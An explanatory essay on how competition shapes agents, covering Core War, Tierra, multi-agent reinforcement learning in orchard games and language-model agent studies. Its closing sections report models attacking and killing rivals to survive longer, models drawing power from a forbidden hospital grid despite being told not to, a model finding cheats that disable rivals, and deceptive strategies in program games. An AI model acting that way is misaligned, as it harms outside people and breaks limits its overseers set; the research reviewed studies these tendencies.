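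When defence is easy, whoever reaches a resource first can keep it, even if that is a locust. If two groups set out from the same place for the same galaxies and one is 1 percent faster, it arrives first everywhere and keeps everything, provided nobody can dislodge it. If the groups instead start far apart and expand in separate spheres, being 1 percent faster brings only about 3 percent more volume. The importance of speed therefore depends on how much unclaimed territory the groups are racing for, as well as on who would win a war. The same comment lists a race to launch space probes as a separate serious danger, because it could put agents that stop to reflect at a disadvantage.

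Authorities could instead suppress the dangerous kinds of competition, by banning the creation of locust-like agents or by limiting reproduction, expansion and weapons. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a lot of this, but the prospect frightens him. Controls strong enough to stop every dangerous competitor could also support a tyranny, or protect an incompetent monopoly from better rivals. The restrictions may also differ from what their advocates wanted. And a civilisation that had given up competing would be unprepared for competitors from outside.

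How much control is justified depends partly on how bad unrestrained competition would be. The "locusts" that might win it would have to be intelligent enough to build spacecraft and solve new problems. If consciousness comes with such intelligence, their world might contain a great deal of conscious experience, and even some of what people value. Carlsmith considers this an open question, but thinks the risk of a very bad outcome is too great to leave competition unrestrained.

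In a keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Millidge argued for less pessimism on the grounds that human values are not arbitrary, because they came out of the same harsh competition that produced complex life. This is evidence that competition can produce agents with values worth having. But competition between AIs might not do so again, since AIs could differ greatly from humans in how they reproduce, cooperate and depend on one another.

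### Whether competition ever stops shaping values

Some people expect competition to eventually stop favouring some values over others. Once agents can plan far ahead, they can all behave as competitively as necessary and postpone pursuing what they really want. If they can also build successors with exactly the same values as their own, the mixture of values at that point could last indefinitely. Differences in values would then affect how agents use their resources but not how many they get.

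This requires agents to check their successors, and agents that care less about the result can check less. Suppose one lineage doubles in size every generation, while an otherwise identical one grows by a factor of 1.8 because it spends a tenth of its resources checking that its successors share its values. After 20 generations, the first lineage is about eight times as large as the second.

A lineage that grows faster by not checking its successors' values may not spread the original ones. If 5 percent of unchecked successors adopt new values in each generation, the original values still spread faster than they would with checks. If 20 percent do, an agent that cares about its values does better to check, even though the unchecked lineage is still larger. Selection could therefore favour some indifference to successors' values. The changes would also keep producing new values for selection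 to act on. But there is also pressure against such indifference, because an agent whose successors change too much soon has no descendants that resemble it.

A single dominant power could try to end the selection process by preventing rivals from arising, but it would have to prevent them inside its own organisation too. Carlsmith notes that selection takes place at many levels, and the departments or copies that make up a dominant AI could compete with one another for resources even if the AI had no outside rivals. If the AI suppressed all of that competition, it might lose its ability to learn and adapt.

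Even endless competition need not produce a single kind of winner. Carlsmith points out that A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, as happens with the killer, sensitive and resistant bacteria. He adds that the winner can depend on the environment, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. An agent's environment may consist mostly of other agents, so the values that do well depend on which values are already common, and early choices about what to build could have lasting effects.

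## Evolved programs that fight for a computer

D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney introduced the programming game Core War in 1984. Players write short programs, called warriors, that share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash one another. The last warrior running wins. A warrior's environment consists almost entirely of its rivals.

The standard memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. Each warrior starts at a random place with one process, a marker that moves through memory and executes the instructions it finds. The computer executes one instruction for each warrior in turn. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its own code and its rival's. One type of instruction ends any process that executes it, so a warrior attacks by writing that instruction where a rival is about to run. A warrior with no processes left is out of the game.

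### Bombers, replicators and scanners

Most warriors belong to one of three families or combine several. Bombers write fatal instructions at intervals throughout memory without knowing where the rival is. Replicators copy themselves to many places and run all the copies. Scanners search memory and attack where they find something. Players call these families stone, paper and scissors respectively, and Corewar Docs' *Strategies* explains why the comparison fits.

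Replicators usually beat bombers, because a bomb destroys one copy and leaves the others running. The remaining copies then run faster, since every warrior gets the same processor time however many processes it has, and eventually they overwrite the bomber. Scanners usually beat replicators, because they find the copies quickly. The scanner makes the replicator start many useless processes, which use up its turns, and then the scanner clears the memory. Bombers usually beat scanners, because their bombs act as decoys that the scanner wastes time attacking. The scanner is also longer than the bomber, so a blind attack is more likely to hit it.

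The best family therefore depends on the opponents. Suppose half the warriors in a tournament are replicators, 30 percent are bombers and 20 percent are scanners, and each family always beats the one it usually beats. Against random opponents, a scanner wins 50 percent of its matches and loses 30 percent. A replicator wins 30 percent and loses 20 percent, while a bomber wins 20 percent and loses 50 percent. If successful warriors left more copies, scanners would spread, giving bombers more opponents they could beat. The killer, resistant and sensitive bacteria follow a similar cycle.

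Combining two families doesn't reliably escape the cycle. In *Paper*, a short guide for players, wangsawm judges a hybrid to be about as effective as the average of its parts. But a game of this kind can have an outright winner. In 1961, programmers at Bell Labs stopped playing a predecessor called Darwin after only a few weeks because one of them had written a program that nobody could beat.

### Parasites in Tierra

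People wrote those early warriors and chose which ones to improve. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a world in which programs evolved without anyone scoring them. Ray put a single self-copying program of 80 instructions into a memory with room for 60,000. Random errors altered some of the copies. Once memory was about 80 percent full, a routine called the "reaper" began removing programs, generally the oldest first, but sooner if they made many errors. Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer, partly because evolving programs could be hard to eradicate if they spread to real machines.

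Copying brings a larger reward in Tierra than in Core War. In Core War, a program's copies share one allowance of processor time, so copying protects the program but gives it no extra time. Each program in Tierra has its own allowance, so a lineage that copies itself faster takes over more of the computer. Programs in Tierra can't destroy each other directly, however, because they can read and run one another's instructions but can't overwrite them.

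Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. A single error could make a program miscalculate where it ended and produce offspring with only 45 instructions and no copying code. These parasites couldn't reproduce alone, but they could run the copying code of a complete program nearby. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, reports that they could reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy. They harmed hosts only by competing with them. When parasites became too common, many couldn't find a host nearby, so they made errors and the reaper removed them. The hosts then recovered.

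Some hosts evolved immunity to parasites. According to Ars Electronica, an immune host doesn't retain the record of its own size and location, and a parasite running the host's code loses its own record too. The host has to re-examine itself before each copy, so the defence uses processor time. Some parasites then began re-examining themselves as well, which let them get around the defence.

Other hosts, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, captured the processor of any parasite that ran the host's copying code. The code kept control of the processor and gave it the host's size and location, so from then on it copied the host and the parasite could no longer reproduce. Like Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliators, these hosts did nothing to programs that left them alone, and they drove the parasites to extinction.

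The winners were now nearly all alike, and programs of 61 instructions soon evolved that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, because they relied on one another to pass control back. This made them vulnerable to a cheater of 27 instructions, which spread by sitting between two of them and taking control as it passed from one to the other.

Exploitation could also prevent a few types from taking over. In an experiment reported in *Ecology*, Ray switched off mutation and started with 20 sizes of non-parasitic program. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes were left. When he added one type of parasite, 16 sizes were left, including the parasite. Parasites also arise in systems other than Tierra, and Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg wrote in 2021 that their emergence appears inevitable in evolving systems of replicators.

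### Digital Red Queen

Ray doubted that Core War programs could evolve, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. Researchers later evolved such programs, though mostly for small memories. A language model makes the search easier because it can suggest changes that are more likely to work than random ones. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, to write and modify the programs. In preliminary tests, larger models brought no significant improvement.

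The method starts with one warrior. In the first round, the search looks for a program that beats it. In the second round, a new warrior has to do well against both of these. The search keeps adding each new champion to the set of opponents and never changes the old ones. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists use her to describe species that have to keep adapting to keep up with their competitors.

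Within each round, the search sorts programs by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best program of each type. The language model picks one of these at random and modifies it, and the new version replaces the current best of its type if it scores higher. The search did worse when it kept only the single best program overall, especially in later rounds.

A battle between N warriors distributes N points evenly over 80,000 steps, and the warriors still running at each step share that step's points equally. If two warriors both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one kills the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 and its victim gets 0.5. If there are four warriors and one kills another halfway through, each of the three survivors gets about 1.17, so the killer gains no more than the bystanders. The same would be true on a server that divided a disabled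 agent's share equally among the remaining agents.

The researchers first evolved warriors against fixed opponents, running a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Without evolution, a program from the language model beat an average of 1.7 percent of the human warriors. At least one evolved program could beat or tie each of 96.3 percent of the human warriors. But a typical evolved program could beat or tie only 27.9 percent, because it had adapted to one opponent's weaknesses. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem in other adversarial games, where improvement stalls against fixed opponents. It also proposes adding past champions to the opposition.

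Kumar and colleagues then ran the full method 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior. Each run lasted 20 rounds and produced one collection of programs per round, for a total of 1,920 collections. To measure how general the champions were, the researchers tested them against 317 human-written warriors. The average share that a champion beat or tied rose over the rounds. One of the strongest evolved warriors beat 80.1 percent and tied another 4.4 percent.

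Champions from different runs also behaved more alike over time, increasingly doing well and badly against the same human warriors, though their code didn't become more alike. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a summary from the company that took part in the research, compares this to the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats. The tendency was weak. It showed up only in averages over many runs, and the researchers estimated that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. All the runs used the same language model, which may have contributed to the similarity. *DEI* (2026), a follow-up, uses several models, but they exchange champions, so similarities between their warriors wouldn't show whether champions become alike without a shared model.

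The highest-scoring warriors ran many processes and used little memory. Among warriors with few processes, those that spread widely through memory did best. These comparisons are rough because they average scores against different opponents, but the researchers' explanation is plausible. A rival has to stop every one of a warrior's processes to eliminate it, so selection for outliving rivals favoured programs that were hard to kill.

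Some groups of three champions formed a cycle, in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. There were 77 percent fewer of these cycles when each new warrior had to face up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest one, but some remained. A warrior that faces only the latest champion isn't penalised for losing to an older one. Selection outside the laboratory may work more like this, because strategies that have died out are no longer there to compete against.

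*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) found another sign that success against fixed opponents can be misleading. It had language models write warriors and revise them between rounds. On a ladder of 264 human-written warriors, ordered from weakest to strongest, GPT-5 mini climbed highest, beating the 260th. Yet it had the lowest Core War rating of the eight models when they competed against one another. The highest-rated model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached only 205th on the ladder. The ladder scores come from each model's best of five attempts, and newer models have since superseded all of these, so the contrast matters more than the exact ranks.

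In Core War, the winner changed from one round to the next 18.2 percent of the time with two players and 48.4 percent of the time with six. Some of this increase is expected by chance, because winners picked at random would change 50 percent of the time with two players and 83 percent with six. Relative to these random rates, the winner still changed more often with six players.

### Whether winners need to be complex

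In *Games between Programs* (2026), Wolfram asked whether competition favours complexity. He played every possible program of certain simple types against every other. Most of his programs have a few internal states. Each state determines the program's next move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. There are 22 distinct programs with two states and 956 with three.

He began with a game in which one player wins a point from the other if their moves match and loses a point to the other if they don't. Among the three-state programs, average scores were not strongly related to the complexity of behaviour, which he measured by how much the record of a program's moves could be compressed. Among cellular automata, another type of program, the highest scorers tended to behave more simply.

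Adding states helped more. Against all the two-state programs, the best two-state program averaged 0.15 points per round and the best three-state program averaged 0.59. A ten-state program that Wolfram found through repeated random changes eventually beat all 22 two-state programs. It settled into different states against different opponents, so it could use something like a separate plan for each.

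Extra states carry no penalty in these games, whereas a longer warrior is a larger target and a longer Tierra program takes more time to copy. Ray could vary the penalty for length in Tierra by changing how he allotted processor time. When all programs received equal time, small ones spread. When he allotted time in proportion to length, programs of around 80 instructions dominated at first, but after a long period of stability they abruptly gave way to programs of 400 to 800. The way an environment divides its resources can therefore determine whether selection favours larger programs.

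Wolfram also tried the prisoner's dilemma. The best two-state program cooperated until its opponent first defected, and defected forever after that. Tit for tat, the winner of Axelrod's tournament, ranked much lower. Wolfram had always been suspicious of that tournament because it included only the programs that people happened to submit. But his own method gives equal weight to every possible program, including many that selection would soon remove. Permanent defection probably gains much of its advantage from opponents that keep cooperating regardless. Once those are gone, the unforgiving program and tit for tat cooperate with each other. The ranking also depends on the length of the contest, since the unforgiving program took the lead only after 13 rounds.

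The Core War results suggest that rough predictions of a program's success are possible, although Wolfram concludes that the only way to know which program will win is usually to run the contest. A simple statistical model given only a warrior's source code could explain 46 percent of the variation in how many human-written warriors that warrior beat or tied. Agents that can read each other's code might therefore be able to judge a rival's strength without fighting, and avoid some of the fights that uncertainty causes.

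### When attacking is the only way to win

A warrior that never attacks can at best tie, unless its rival crashes by itself. In Kumar and colleagues' scoring, total points are fixed as long as any warrior is running, so one can gain only if another loses. A warrior also can't retreat and try again later, a condition that favours hawks in the Hawk-Dove game. Attacking takes no time away from productive work, whereas an agent on the shared server gives up paid work to fight. These rules make attack almost compulsory, so its frequency among evolved warriors is not evidence of a general tendency to attack.

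The experiments are more informative about what selection favours once a fight is unavoidable. Running many copies can help a program more than having a better weapon, and programs that evolve against a narrow range of opponents become specialists that fail against all others. These lessons could apply, for example, to malware that removes other malware.

Tierra has the opposite limitation. Its rules prevented programs from destroying each other's code, so the absence of such attacks isn't evidence that the programs wouldn't have evolved them. They still evolved other ways to exploit rivals, including capturing a parasite's processor, which Ray hadn't designed into the original program. Blocking one form of attack may therefore shift competition to other forms rather than end it.

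An experiment can show how often agents would choose to attack only if they can also gain peacefully. Suppose two warriors could each do useful work for 80,000 turns, earning one unit per turn. One of them could instead spend the first 20,000 turns disabling the other. If it then received its victim's turns as well as its own, it would earn 120,000 units instead of 80,000. Attacking would earn more than working as long as disabling the rival took fewer than 40,000 turns.

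## Reinforcement learners that can remove each other

In the game Gathering, two reinforcement learners can gain without attacking each other, unlike players in Core War. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses the game to study when agents learn to attack a rival they could ignore.

### Apples and beams

Two agents move around a grid and earn one point for each apple they collect. A collected apple grows back after a set number of steps. Either agent can fire a beam in a straight line, and an agent that takes two hits disappears from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself while its rival is gone.

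The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away. Each agent had its own neural network, which took part of the grid as input and estimated how many points each move would eventually bring. The agents began by moving at random and increasingly chose the moves with the highest estimates. They trained for 40 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps each. Neither agent reasoned about what the other was learning.

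Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When an agent's rate of firing changed later, it almost always rose.

A simplified example shows why both settings matter. Suppose an agent can collect up to 20 apples in 100 steps, and the grid grows 20 in that time. Two agents that share the grid get 10 each. If one removes the other for 25 steps, it collects 5 apples during the removal instead of 2.5. Lining up two hits might take ten steps, during which the attacker misses one apple, for a net gain of 1.5. If removal lasted only five steps, the attacker would gain half an apple and lose one. If the grid grew 40 apples or more, both agents would be collecting as fast as they could, so removing a rival would gain nothing.

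Leibo and colleagues then worked out what kind of game the agents were playing. They took peaceful agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. They played these agents against each other in pairs and averaged the scores, which gave a two-by-two payoff table like the one for hawks and doves. They repeated this for each combination of settings. Some combinations produced no dilemma, but most of those that did produced a Prisoner's Dilemma.

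Agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma have two reasons to attack. An agent facing a peaceful rival does better by removing it and taking all the apples, which the researchers call greed, and an agent facing an aggressive rival does better by fighting back, which they call fear. Fighting back helps because two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does. In Hawk-Dove terms, hawks take over when losing a fight does less harm than the prize is worth, as is the case in Gathering.

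### Why larger networks attacked more

The researchers also varied how much weight the learners gave to future points, and more patient agents attacked more often. An attacker spends time aiming now to get more apples later, so it has to value those later apples. At the default setting, each step of delay takes 1 percent off a point's value, so a point 25 steps away counts for 78 percent of an immediate one. If each step took off 10 percent, it would count for only 7 percent. Even patient agents stayed peaceful when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them.

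Agents that learned from a store of a million steps of past experience attacked less than agents that learned from a store of 100,000. The researchers suggest that extra experience with a rival improves an agent's dodging more than its aim.

Agents with larger neural networks attacked more, probably because hitting a moving rival is difficult, while collecting apples hardly depends on what the rival does. A small network may therefore learn to collect apples but never learn to aim well.

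A second game, Wolfpack, reversed this effect. Two wolves chase a prey, and when either catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are close. Cooperating is harder to learn than hunting alone, because a wolf has to find its partner before the hunt or wait beside the prey until the partner arrives. Wolves with larger networks hunted alone less often. Like the first game, Wolfpack could produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, so one couldn't predict from the payoff table alone that larger networks make agents more aggressive in the first game and more cooperative in Wolfpack.

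These results suggest that extra capability favours whichever behaviour is harder to learn. The evidence is limited because the researchers compared only two network sizes, and the default network had just two layers of 32 units. The effect should fade once agents are capable enough to learn both behaviours easily, and the payoffs would then matter more.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, whether more sophisticated agents helped or harmed depended on the ratio of a shared resource's capacity to the number of agents. The agents repeatedly decided whether to try to use the resource without knowing how many others it could serve. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning and a mixture of different language models each made dangerous overloads more common. The risk of overload was lower when the agents formed groups.

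### Twelve learners and an orchard that can die

Apples in Gathering always grow back. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) gave twelve agents an orchard that they could destroy. At each step, an empty spot had a 10 percent chance of growing a new apple if more than four apples were nearby, but only a 1 percent chance if one or two were. If no apples were left nearby, nothing grew there until the next episode. Agents could again fire a beam, and a single hit removed a rival for 25 steps.

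An agent alone in a small orchard learned to leave enough apples for regrowth, but the twelve agents together did not. For about 900 episodes they became better at finding apples and learned to stop firing, because firing gained them nothing. Then they became so efficient that they stripped the orchard. At the worst point, the apples ran out about halfway through each episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as they had when they moved at random.

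As apples became scarce, agents learned to fire at a rival to remove it before it took one of the last ones. They then learned to do this when apples were less scarce, and later when apples were fairly plentiful. The orchard began to recover from about episode 1,500, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level, even though the agents were attacking one another more than ever.

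The attacks helped because a removed agent can't pick apples. If each of the twelve agents misses 25 steps out of every 100, an average of nine are harvesting at any time. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the orchard before the episode ended. Fighting therefore partly substituted for an agreement to harvest less. It did little harm because a hit destroyed nothing and the victim soon came back.

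Agents that fired earned more than agents that didn't, whatever the mixture of the two. Firing was therefore the winning policy for each individual, and the only stable outcome was for all twelve to fire. But the group did best with five agents that fired and seven that didn't. Once more than five agents were peaceful, each additional peaceful agent raised the earnings of those that fired and lowered the earnings of the other peaceful agents.

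### Territory and inequality

In another version, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents fire. It learned to stay in a small part of the orchard and drive everyone else out. Because no one else could take the apples it left, it could let them regrow. The other eleven stripped most of the remaining orchard, and the armed agent collected more apples than they did. This resource capture protected the armed agent's part of the orchard but left the other agents worse off.

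The researchers then armed all twelve agents again and added walls. Inequality was greatest when each walled region had a single entrance, which one agent could easily guard. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region was richer. An early lead brought no lasting advantage when regions had several entrances or no walls.

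In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents with newer learning methods in similar orchards. One was open, one had rooms with a single entrance, and one had rooms with two entrances, which took two agents to defend. The researchers also varied the weight that each agent's reward gave to apples collected by others. At a weight of 0.5, for example, another agent's apple is worth half as much to an agent as its own. The table gives the average returns.

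| Weight on others' apples | Open orchard | Rooms with one entrance | Rooms with two entrances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 | 420 | 338 | 342 |

Walls made almost no difference to purely selfish agents. Giving agents a small stake in one another's success (a weight of 0.25) barely helped them in the open orchard, but it nearly tripled returns in the rooms with one entrance and nearly doubled them in the rooms with two. One selfish agent could ruin the open orchard for everyone, but it took more than one to ruin the single-entrance rooms.

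Selfish agents in these orchards didn't achieve the recovery that the 2017 agents did. One possible reason is that a hit makes an intruder start again elsewhere, which may protect the orchard less than removing the intruder for 25 steps. In many runs, all agents also shared one neural network, so no agent could learn to guard a room before the others did. The study therefore doesn't directly test whether fighting can save a shared stock.

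Removal is permanent in some of the games in Melting Pot, a collection of tests for multi-agent learning. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a game in which agents claim territory and can remove their neighbours or permanently destroy resources. Its designers expect agents that divide the land fairly to do much worse against an aggressor if they have forgotten how to defend themselves. Maynard Smith and Price's Mice created the same weakness in a population of Retaliators. The designers also note that a newcomer among aggressive agents can often do best by waiting for a battle and then claiming the losers' land.

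Agents can become aggressive without being rewarded for aggression. In another territory game, an agent is eliminated after two hits, according to the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes an aggressive opponent built for this game. The opponent was rewarded only for territory, but it trained alongside agents that earned extra points for firing, and it learned to invade its neighbours frequently and claim their resources. A developer that rewards attacks in one product could similarly make other firms' agents more aggressive if those agents learn in the same environment as the product.

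### Programs written by language models

With language models, researchers can skip most of this trial and error. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since overtaken by newer models, to write programs for a ten-agent version of Gathering. Each model wrote a program, then revised it three times using feedback on its results. All ten agents ran the same program. They could call a ready-made function that found which rivals the beam would hit, so difficulty aiming no longer made peaceful play more likely.

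The instructions always asked for the highest possible reward per agent, but the feedback came in two forms. One gave only the average reward, and the other also gave the group's total harvest, how equally agents shared it, how long apples remained available and how rarely agents attacked one another.

When the only feedback was the average reward, a representative program divided the grid into ten strips but also included detailed rules for combat. Agents fired at any rival that was one hit from removal, chased wounded rivals and fled when they were wounded themselves. With the fuller feedback, a representative program assigned each square to the agent that could reach it soonest. Its agents never fired, and the boundaries between them shifted as they moved.

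The peaceful programs didn't score much higher, so the feedback had a clearer effect on how the agents behaved than on how much they collected. Gemini's programs averaged 4.58 apples per step with the simple feedback and 4.59 with the fuller feedback. The maximum was about 4.8, since there were roughly 120 apples and each took 25 steps to grow back. Claude's average rose from 3.47 to 3.53, but its results with the fuller feedback ranged from 1.60 to 4.58, so the improvement is unreliable.

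Fighting could only waste time in this experiment. Removing another agent and taking its apples didn't raise the average reward, because both agents ran the same program and counted equally. It also couldn't protect the apple supply, because apples grew back on a fixed timer however many agents were picking them. The combat rules were a mistake by the standard the model had been given, and the fuller feedback may have helped it identify the mistake.

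The extra measures helped more in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if agents keep a river clean. An agent loses a point each time it cleans, but everyone benefits. Gemini's score rose from 1.79 to 2.75 with the fuller feedback. The average reward can be low because too few agents are cleaning or because too many are. The other measures distinguish these problems, because too little cleaning makes the apples run out early, while too much leaves the cleaners far poorer than the rest.

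In a separate test, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of cheating in Cleanup. One cheat permanently disabled the attacker's nine rivals. When the rivals were simple programs that never cleaned, the attacker's score rose from 17 to 103. When they were better programs that kept the river clean, its score barely changed, from 104 to 103, because the attacker had removed both its competitors for the apples and the agents that made the apples grow. Disabling a rival is therefore much less attractive when the attacker depends on the rival's work.

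### Changing the goal

In a follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) let Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the instructions, feedback and helper functions that another language model used to write programs. It kept a change only if the resulting programs scored higher on a chosen goal. In Gathering, now with four agents, the goal was the total harvest. In all four runs, the resulting programs divided the orchard into territories and harvested almost equal amounts, even though the goal didn't reward equality.

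In Cleanup, the results depended on whether the goal was the group's total or the score of its worst-off agent.

| Model writing the programs | Goal | Group's points per step | Worst-off agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Highest total | 3.20 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best result for the worst-off agent | 3.16 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Highest total | 3.12 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Best result for the worst-off agent | 2.57 | 179 |

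When the goal was the highest total score, the programs made the same agents clean all the time, which left those agents with negative scores. Programs meant to maximize the worst-off agent's score made agents take turns cleaning in three of the four runs, and in the other run all the agents switched between cleaning and collecting at the same time. Pursuing this second goal reduced the total by only about 1 percent with Gemini but reduced it more with Claude Sonnet, apparently because Sonnet had more trouble programming the more complicated schedules.

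None of these programs had to survive against a competitor. A single author wrote the code for every agent, so an agent assigned to clean had to do so, and one that never fired was in no danger from a neighbour that did. Gallego notes that this turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, and that self-interested agents would not necessarily settle on the same solutions. A rival with different code could exploit them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied games in which each language model submits its own program and the programs' code is visible. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, but others maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive.

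### Language models that choose their own moves

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested what happens when each agent decides for itself. They placed five language-model agents in an orchard like the one from 2017 and asked each for a move at every step. The agents couldn't communicate. They played five rounds of up to 400 steps in the same orchard and could carry written notes from one round to the next. Firing at a rival sent it back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps, but earned no points.

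Eight models each played in a team of five copies, and every team used up its orchard in every round. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard alive longest and earned an average of 13.5 points per agent, against 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the other six. Its agents learned to wait for apples to regrow, and their orchard lasted longest in the second round. From the third round on, nearly all of them concluded in their notes that holding back didn't benefit them because the others would take the apples anyway. With no shared program or way to communicate, they didn't trust one another to hold back, even though they were copies of the same model.

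When Claude Opus 5.5 played alongside four other models, its advantage disappeared. The others stripped the orchard quickly, which a single cooperative agent couldn't prevent by eating less, and Claude began to eat apples fast too. In the river-cleaning game, a single cooperative agent could keep the river clean by working harder, and Claude kept cleaning even after two of the other models had almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own, but most of the benefit went to the models that cleaned least.

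Some agents did fire at their rivals. In one game among copies of GPT-6 Sol, two agents sent a third back to a starting point three times within 40 steps. Claude Opus 5.5 fired at the agent that was doing the most to strip the orchard, and noted that firing "once or twice did not stop it". Fighting didn't save the orchard, but the language models had only five rounds. The reinforcement learners in 2017, whose fighting did save it, needed about 1,500 episodes before their harvest began to recover.

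## Language-model agents that can attack or lock out rivals

In Guo, Fang and colleagues' orchard, agents could drive a rival away only briefly. Other experiments let language-model agents kill a rival, lock it out of a machine or cancel its work. Reinforcement learners begin with random moves, but language-model agents already have tendencies from their training, so they may attack or hold back on the first turn, before the experiment has rewarded or punished any move.

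### Two agents and no food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still. It gained 50 by reaching a food source and died when its energy ran out. It could also give energy to others, spend 150 units to reproduce, or attack a nearby agent, killing it and taking its energy. The researchers gave the agents no goal and didn't tell them to survive.

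In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The researchers ran this test with eight models, then ran it again after adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the instructions. The table gives the percentage of trials with an attack or a gift of energy.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in the "game" | Shared in the "game" |
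|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, and the standard deviations fit exactly six observations per condition. GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five of six trials with the original instructions and in one of six with the added sentence. If the sentence had no effect, six attacks in twelve trials would be split at least this unevenly between the two conditions about 8 percent of the time. Results of zero attacks are also weak evidence, since a model that attacks a third of the time would make no attacks in six trials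 about 9 percent of the time. Newer models have since replaced all eight models tested.

Under the rules, an agent could live longer by attacking first. The instructions listed how much energy an agent would lose by moving, staying still or sending a message, but listed no loss for attacking, and a dead victim couldn't retaliate. An agent that stayed still would survive about 20 turns, or about 40 if it killed its neighbour on the first turn. Yet five of the eight models never attacked. In many trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died.

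Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct that models absorb from human writing. Combined with a second test, however, the results look more like reactions to each scenario as described than like a fixed drive to stay alive. In that test, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure and put deadly poison in the way. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half of the trials without food, obeyed every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed in only a third of trials, though it had readily given away its own energy when there was no food.

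The researchers also tried replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or simply "attack", and behaviour stayed much the same. The description of the situation apparently affected GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash more than the name of the action did. But in every version, agents filled in a form each turn that had a line for naming a victim.

In longer simulations with food, agents could also reproduce, up to a limit of 60. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents tried to reproduce often and shared little. All agents in a population ran the same model with the same instructions, so an attacker's offspring were no more inclined to attack than other agents' offspring. Attacking therefore couldn't spread even if attackers had more offspring.

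### Power taken from hospitals

An agent short of resources can also take them from people outside the contest. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) had four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns, each of which used up one unit of power. The agents could draw 0.5 to 5 units at a time from a shared battery or give power to one another. They could also take 10 units at a time from a power grid, but were warned in the instructions that the grid served hospitals and homes and that using it was forbidden.

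The study covered 11 models in 570 runs. When power was scarcest, every agent could survive by taking 2.5 units from the battery. Scarcity significantly changed how often five of the models used the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, used it an average of 19.7 times per run when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce.

The agents' need for power explains little of their grid use. Using the grid 31.3 times supplied about 78 units per agent, but each agent needed only 2.5 more than it started with. In the runs with plentiful power, agents used the grid often even though they started with enough to last the whole game, and they used it more when power was scarce.

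Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never used the grid. The models that consistently respected the ban survived less than half the time. They died because they divided the battery badly and almost never gave one another power. An equal division would have saved all of them without harming anyone, so the result doesn't show that agents had to break the rule to survive.

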